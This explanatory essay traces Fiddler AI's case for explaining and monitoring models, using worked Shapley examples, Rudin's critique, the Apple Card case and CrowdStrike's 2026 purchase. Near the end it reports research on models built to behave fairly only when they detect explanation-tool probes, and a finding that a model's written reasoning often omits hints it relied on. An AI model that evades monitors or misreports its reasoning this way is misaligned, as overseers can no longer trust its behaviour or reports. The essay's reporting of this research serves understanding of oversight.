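Gade had watched engineers use the feed debugger and employees use "Why am I seeing this?". If Facebook could build such tools, he asked in an interview that Fiddler summarised, "why not everyone else?" Across his interviews, the argument for the company runs roughly like this:

1. Companies are adopting models that they can't explain.
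2. As a result, they struggle to fix faults, overlook unfair treatment and lose people's trust.
3. Facebook's experience shows that tools for explaining and monitoring models help.
4. Most companies don't have the engineers to build these tools.
5. They should therefore buy them from a specialist.

The argument also assumes that what helped with a social feed will help with a bank loan or a medical scan.

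### Three motives and a co-founder

Gade gave Datacast three reasons for starting Fiddler. Explaining complex models was a hard and poorly understood technical problem. The work could benefit society directly, whereas he thought a company selling databases or networking equipment was several steps removed from social impact. He also expected people to pay for it, because executives as well as engineers worried about AI, and many executives saw it as "black magic".

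Buyers were hard to find because many companies hadn't heard of explainability tools, so Fiddler promoted the idea while it was still building the product. Gade often travelled to New York to meet people in financial services, the company's main target, and machine-learning teams there tried early versions and told him what they wanted. He wasn't yet asking them to pay, so their interest shows that the problem was real to them, but not how much they would spend to solve it.

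His co-founder, Amit Paka, had been a classmate in graduate school and a colleague at Microsoft. Gade had never founded a company, but Paka had founded two, which PayPal and Samsung bought. Paka led product development for Fiddler's first three years and then took over operations. Insight Partners led a $32 million investment in 2021, and the company's other backers include In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies.

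### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

The name Fiddler refers to fiddling with a model's inputs to see how its output changes. Gade told AIM Research that the company treats each model as a black box and tests, for example, whether it would still approve someone with a salary of $10,000. This doesn't require access to the model's internal workings, so the same software can examine a neural network or a set of decision trees.

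Fiddler's early product used attribution, which divides a model's output among its inputs. Its algorithms drew on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a total among the people who contributed to it. An invented lender can show how the rule works. Its model predicts these risks of default:

| | Small loan | Large loan |
|---|---|---|
| Normal income | 10% | 20% |
| Low income | 25% | 45% |

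An applicant with a low income asks for a large loan, and the model predicts a 45 per cent risk. That is 35 points above the 10 per cent risk for someone with a normal income and a small loan. To divide the 35 points, the software changes one input at a time:

- If it changes the loan first, the risk rises by 10 points, from 10 to 20 per cent. Changing the income then adds 25.
- If it changes the income first, the risk rises by 15 points, from 10 to 25 per cent. Changing the loan then adds 20.

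The Shapley value averages the two orders because neither is more correct. The loan gets (10 + 20) ÷ 2 = 15 points and the income gets (25 + 15) ÷ 2 = 20, for a total of 35. On its own, the large loan would add 10 points, and the low income would add 15. The other 10 points arise only when the two occur together, and averaging splits them equally.

Real models have many more inputs. With 20, there are over a million combinations of original and changed values, so software usually tests a sample and estimates the result.

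### Compared with whom?

These figures depend on using a normal income and a small loan as the starting point. Suppose the lender instead compares the same applicant with other low-income people who asked for small loans, whose risk is 25 per cent. The gap is now 20 points. Because everyone in the comparison has a low income, the loan accounts for the whole gap and the income for none of it.

Both answers are correct, but they answer different questions. The first explains why this applicant is riskier than someone with a normal income and a small loan, and the second explains why the applicant is riskier than other people on low incomes.

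The choice could mislead an applicant who wants to know what to change. If the lender refuses anyone with a risk above 22 per cent, a smaller loan won't help, because it only lowers the risk to 25 per cent. A normal income would lower it to 20 per cent, and the lender would approve the large loan. Yet in the comparison with low-income applicants, income's contribution is zero. To find out what would change the decision, the applicant needs an answer to a "what if" question like Gade's rather than a list of contributions.

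Luke Merrick and Ankur Taly, then at Fiddler, examined this problem in *The Explanation Game* (2020). They showed that small differences in how Shapley methods set up the comparison can change the results greatly. Some versions can give substantial credit to inputs the model doesn't use. For example, if a model uses income but ignores postcode, a method that relies on the correlation between them may give postcode part of the credit.

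Merrick and Taly recommend choosing a comparison group that suits the question and reporting how uncertain the estimates are. They also warn that an average over a varied group can hide important differences. If half the comparison group had normal incomes and half had low incomes, all with small loans, the invented applicant's loan would get 17.5 points and their income 10, which isn't the result either half would give on its own.

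This research weakens any claim that a tool can reveal the one reason for a decision, because someone has to choose the comparison. When the decision is a bank's, the bank will often make that choice.

### Does the lesson of a feed carry over to lending?

Some of Facebook's experience applies to banks, whose models also go wrong when the data changes. Banks may notice later than Facebook would. Facebook retrained some ranking models every few hours, but Gade told Datacast that a financial company might leave a risk model alone for more than a year. Then the pandemic changed employment, interest rates and supply chains, and many models no longer matched actual conditions. A lender also has to wait months or years to learn whether a borrower will repay, whereas Facebook can count likes within minutes. Monitoring a model's inputs is therefore more important for the lender, since a fall in accuracy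 may show up too late.

Explanations have to meet a higher standard in lending. As Gade says, a badly chosen advertisement matters much less than a refused loan. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant specific reasons or tell them they can ask for them. Facebook could list the factors that generally influenced its ranking, but a lender needs to identify those that counted against the particular applicant.

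Gade's main example from lending is the Apple Card, a credit card that Goldman Sachs issued for Apple. In 2019 some customers complained that husbands had received credit limits ten or more times higher than their wives'. Gade says customer support could only reply that it was "just the algorithm". He calls this a case of "machine learning failing" and says explainability or monitoring tools could have caught the problem early.

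In March 2021, New York's Department of Financial Services reported that it had analysed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants and found no evidence of unlawful discrimination against women. In the cases people had complained about, the bank could identify the reasons for its decisions, such as credit scores, debts, income and missed payments. Spouses who shared their finances could still have very different credit histories. The department did criticise the card's customer service and lack of transparency.

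The case therefore supports part of Gade's argument. Customers lost trust because nobody gave them a proper explanation, and a good explanation might have prevented much of the anger. But the regulator did not find the unfair model that Gade's account implies. He seems to have told the story after the regulator's report came out, because Fiddler's summary mentions the EU's proposed AI law, which the European Commission published in April 2021. The bank could already identify the reasons for its decisions, so it mainly needed to pass them on to its support staff and customers.

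Finding unfair treatment is also a different task from explaining a decision. Fiddler's product compares a model's results across groups, including combinations of groups. Suppose a lender receives applications from equal numbers of men and women in each of two equally large ethnic groups, A and B. It approves 70 per cent of men in group A and women in group B, but only 30 per cent of women in group A and men in group B. The approval rate is 50 per cent for men, women, group A and group B, so the lender would miss the disparity if it checked sex and ethnicity separately. It can find the disparity by counting approvals for each combination of sex and ethnicity, without knowing how the model works. Explanation is useful afterwards, to find out which inputs produced the gap.

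Gade's strongest examples of explanation come from images. He told AIM Research about a medical model that seemed very accurate at finding cancer in X-rays. An explanation showed that it was picking up marks radiologists had made on them. Monitoring accuracy on similar X-rays would not have revealed this, because the marks made the model seem accurate. In a defence project, a model mistook an underwater aeroplane for a ship, and Fiddler's analysis traced the error to pixels showing a shadow. Gade gives few details of either case, but both explanations pointed to a fault in what the model had learned that a check on the data pipeline could easily miss.

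### Rudin's alternative: avoid the black box

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that companies should make important decisions with models people can understand, rather than use black boxes and buy explanations of them.

Her main objection is that a separate explanation can't be completely faithful. If it matched the model in every case, it would be an equivalent model, and nobody would need the original. If it is simpler, it must be wrong in some cases, and the person using it may not know which. The objection applies most directly to explanations that imitate a complex model with a simpler one. Shapley values don't imitate the model, but they reduce its behaviour to one number per input. In the invented example, those numbers don't show that the extra 10 points arise only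 when a large loan and a low income occur together.

Rudin also disputes that companies must give up accuracy to get a model they can understand. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It can draw on more than 130 pieces of information, yet a few rules based on age, past offences and, optionally, sex were about as accurate on data from Florida. Rudin's team also built an understandable model of loan risk for a 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO, and it was about as accurate as black boxes.

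Gade agrees with some of this. When AIM Research asked him about the supposed trade-off between accuracy and explainability, he called it "somewhat true". He thinks complex models do better with images and language, but that simpler ones can often match them on structured data (data that fits in a table), for example in credit risk. He also mentioned additive models, which calculate a separate effect for each input and add up the effects. If the invented lender used one, a large loan would add the same amount whatever the applicant's income, and anybody could read that amount from the model.

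This is a significant concession from someone whose company first focused on finance. If a simple model predicts defaults just as well, a bank has little reason to choose a complex one and pay for software to explain it. But the bank would still have to monitor the simple model, which can receive bad data or become out of date like any other. Rudin's objection therefore weakens the case for selling attribution more than the case for selling monitoring.

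### Who should supply the explanation?

Gade's point about resources is plausible. Facebook had a large team working on its general machine-learning platform alone, and few companies could afford that. But companies had options besides building everything themselves or buying from Fiddler. Researchers released SHAP, a free tool for calculating Shapley values, in 2017. Google added explanations to its cloud service in 2019, and Amazon did the same in 2020. The nine news organisations whose engineers mostly debugged their recommenders by hand could have used free software, so cost may not be the reason they didn't.

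In a 2019 thread, Gade argued against relying on a cloud provider because the company selling a model shouldn't also be the one explaining it. The seller may lose a customer if an explanation shows that the model relies on something absurd, so it has an interest in making the model look sensible. A separate supplier like Fiddler doesn't have that conflict, and it needs little help from the seller because it treats the model as a black box.

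The supplier does have another conflict of interest, because its customer is usually the company using the model. A bank that pays for explanations may prefer ones that satisfy its regulator and its applicants. Financial auditors are also paid by the companies they audit, and they deal with that conflict partly through professional standards and legal liability. The bank can also influence the result without asking the supplier to do anything dishonest. In the invented example, it could choose low-income applicants as the comparison and then tell a refused applicant that the whole problem was the size of the loan.

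A company could go further and deceive the tool. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built models that discriminated on real data but gave unbiased predictions when they detected the artificial inputs that explanation tools use, so the resulting explanations looked harmless. An outside supplier is a better check than the model's seller, but applicants would have more reason to trust an examiner who was appointed by a regulator and could see the real decisions.

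### From explainability to observability

Monitoring was already the foundation of Fiddler's product when Gade spoke to Datacast. He later told AIM Research that the company had expanded "beyond explainability" to observability, by which he means monitoring, analysing and explaining deployed models together. One reason was that bad data causes many problems, as Facebook's engineers had found. Another was the spread of language models, which can invent facts, leak private information or produce harmful text.

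Fiddler also had to find ways to monitor inputs that are hard to interpret, such as embeddings. It groups the embeddings from the training data into clusters and checks whether new data falls into the same clusters in the same proportions. If 70 per cent of the training images were in a cluster of cats, but most new images fall into a cluster of dogs, the software raises an alert. It can also show sample images from each cluster, so an engineer can see what has changed without knowing what any number in the embedding means.

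Attribution is harder to apply to language models. A credit model produces one number, which the software can divide among a few dozen inputs. A chatbot may receive thousands of words and write several paragraphs, so there is no single number to divide. Even if the software could show which words in the prompt most influenced a false sentence, a company might care more about detecting the sentence before a customer saw it.

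By 2026 Fiddler was selling much of its software for AI agents, which use language models to carry out multi-step tasks. In EconoTimes' *AMD Announces Fiddler AI Collaboration to Monitor Agent Activity* (2026), the chipmaker AMD says that one request to a company's agent can involve hundreds of operations, including searching for documents and taking actions in other systems. The computers may appear to be working normally while the agent uses the wrong document. Fiddler's software records each step so an engineer can trace a bad answer to the document behind it. The feed debugger did a similar job for stories at Facebook.

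Fiddler also uses its own models to block malicious prompts and harmful output, and says they add less than 80 milliseconds to each request (Deutscher, 2026, *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*). A filter like this can be useful even if it doesn't explain why it blocks something.

A record of an agent's steps shows what it did, but not necessarily why. Developers can also read the reasoning that a model writes as it works, but that reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to reach its answer, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time on average.

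### The sale to CrowdStrike

On 3 November 2026 the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike announced that it had agreed to buy Fiddler. The company did not disclose the price, but Otto (2026) reports in *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode, adding AI observability and testing* that the Wall Street Journal put it at $400 million. CrowdStrike plans to sell Fiddler's software as Falcon Observe, part of its Falcon security platform.

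Both companies presented the deal as a response to AI agents. Gade said that businesses have to know what their agents are doing, step in when something goes wrong, and be able to explain why (quoted in Deutscher). CrowdStrike (2026) said its customers would be able to see what each agent did, understand why, and prove that it had kept to its task. Its chief executive, George Kurtz, compared the software to a flight recorder. He argued in a speech that a company can't just tell its regulator that "the model did it" (Alspach, 2026, *CrowdStrike’s 5 Biggest Moves At Fal.Con 2026 Europe*). Gade had made much the same point about the Apple Card.

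If the reported price is right, it is good evidence that Gade was right that there were willing buyers, at least for tools that monitor and control agents. It is weaker evidence about the demand for explanations of individual credit decisions, one of Fiddler's first uses.

CrowdStrike expects to complete the purchase by 31 January 2027, subject to the usual conditions, and EconoTimes still described the deal as proposed on 17 November. CrowdStrike also develops its own AI models under the name SafeMind. If it uses Falcon Observe to explain what SafeMind's agents do, it will both sell the model and explain it, which is the arrangement Gade warned against in 2019.
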